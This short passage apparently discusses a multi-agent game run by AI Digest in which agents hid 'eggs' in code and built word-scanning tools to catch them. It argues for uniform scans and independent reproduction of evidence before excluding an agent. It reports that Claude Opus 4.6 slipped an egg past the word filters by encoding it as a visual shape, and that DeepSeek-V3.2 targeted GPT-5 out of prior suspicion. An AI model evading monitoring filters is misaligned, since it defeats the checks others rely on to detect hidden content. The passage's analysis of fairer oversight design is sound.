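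For AI agents, the case for general rules depends more on avoiding false accusations than on goodwill. The agents in AI Digest's game built tools that scanned new code for words related to eggs. Such a scan can apply the same test to everyone's code, so one agent's suspicion doesn't decide whose work is examined. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, found its pattern in GPT-5's script when it already suspected GPT-5. A general scan can still raise false alarms, and it misses what nobody thought to look for. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got an egg past the word filters by making it a visual shape. The team should also require a second agent to reproduce the evidence before excluding anyone, because any of the other agents could have checked DeepSeek-V3.2's claim about the blank spaces.
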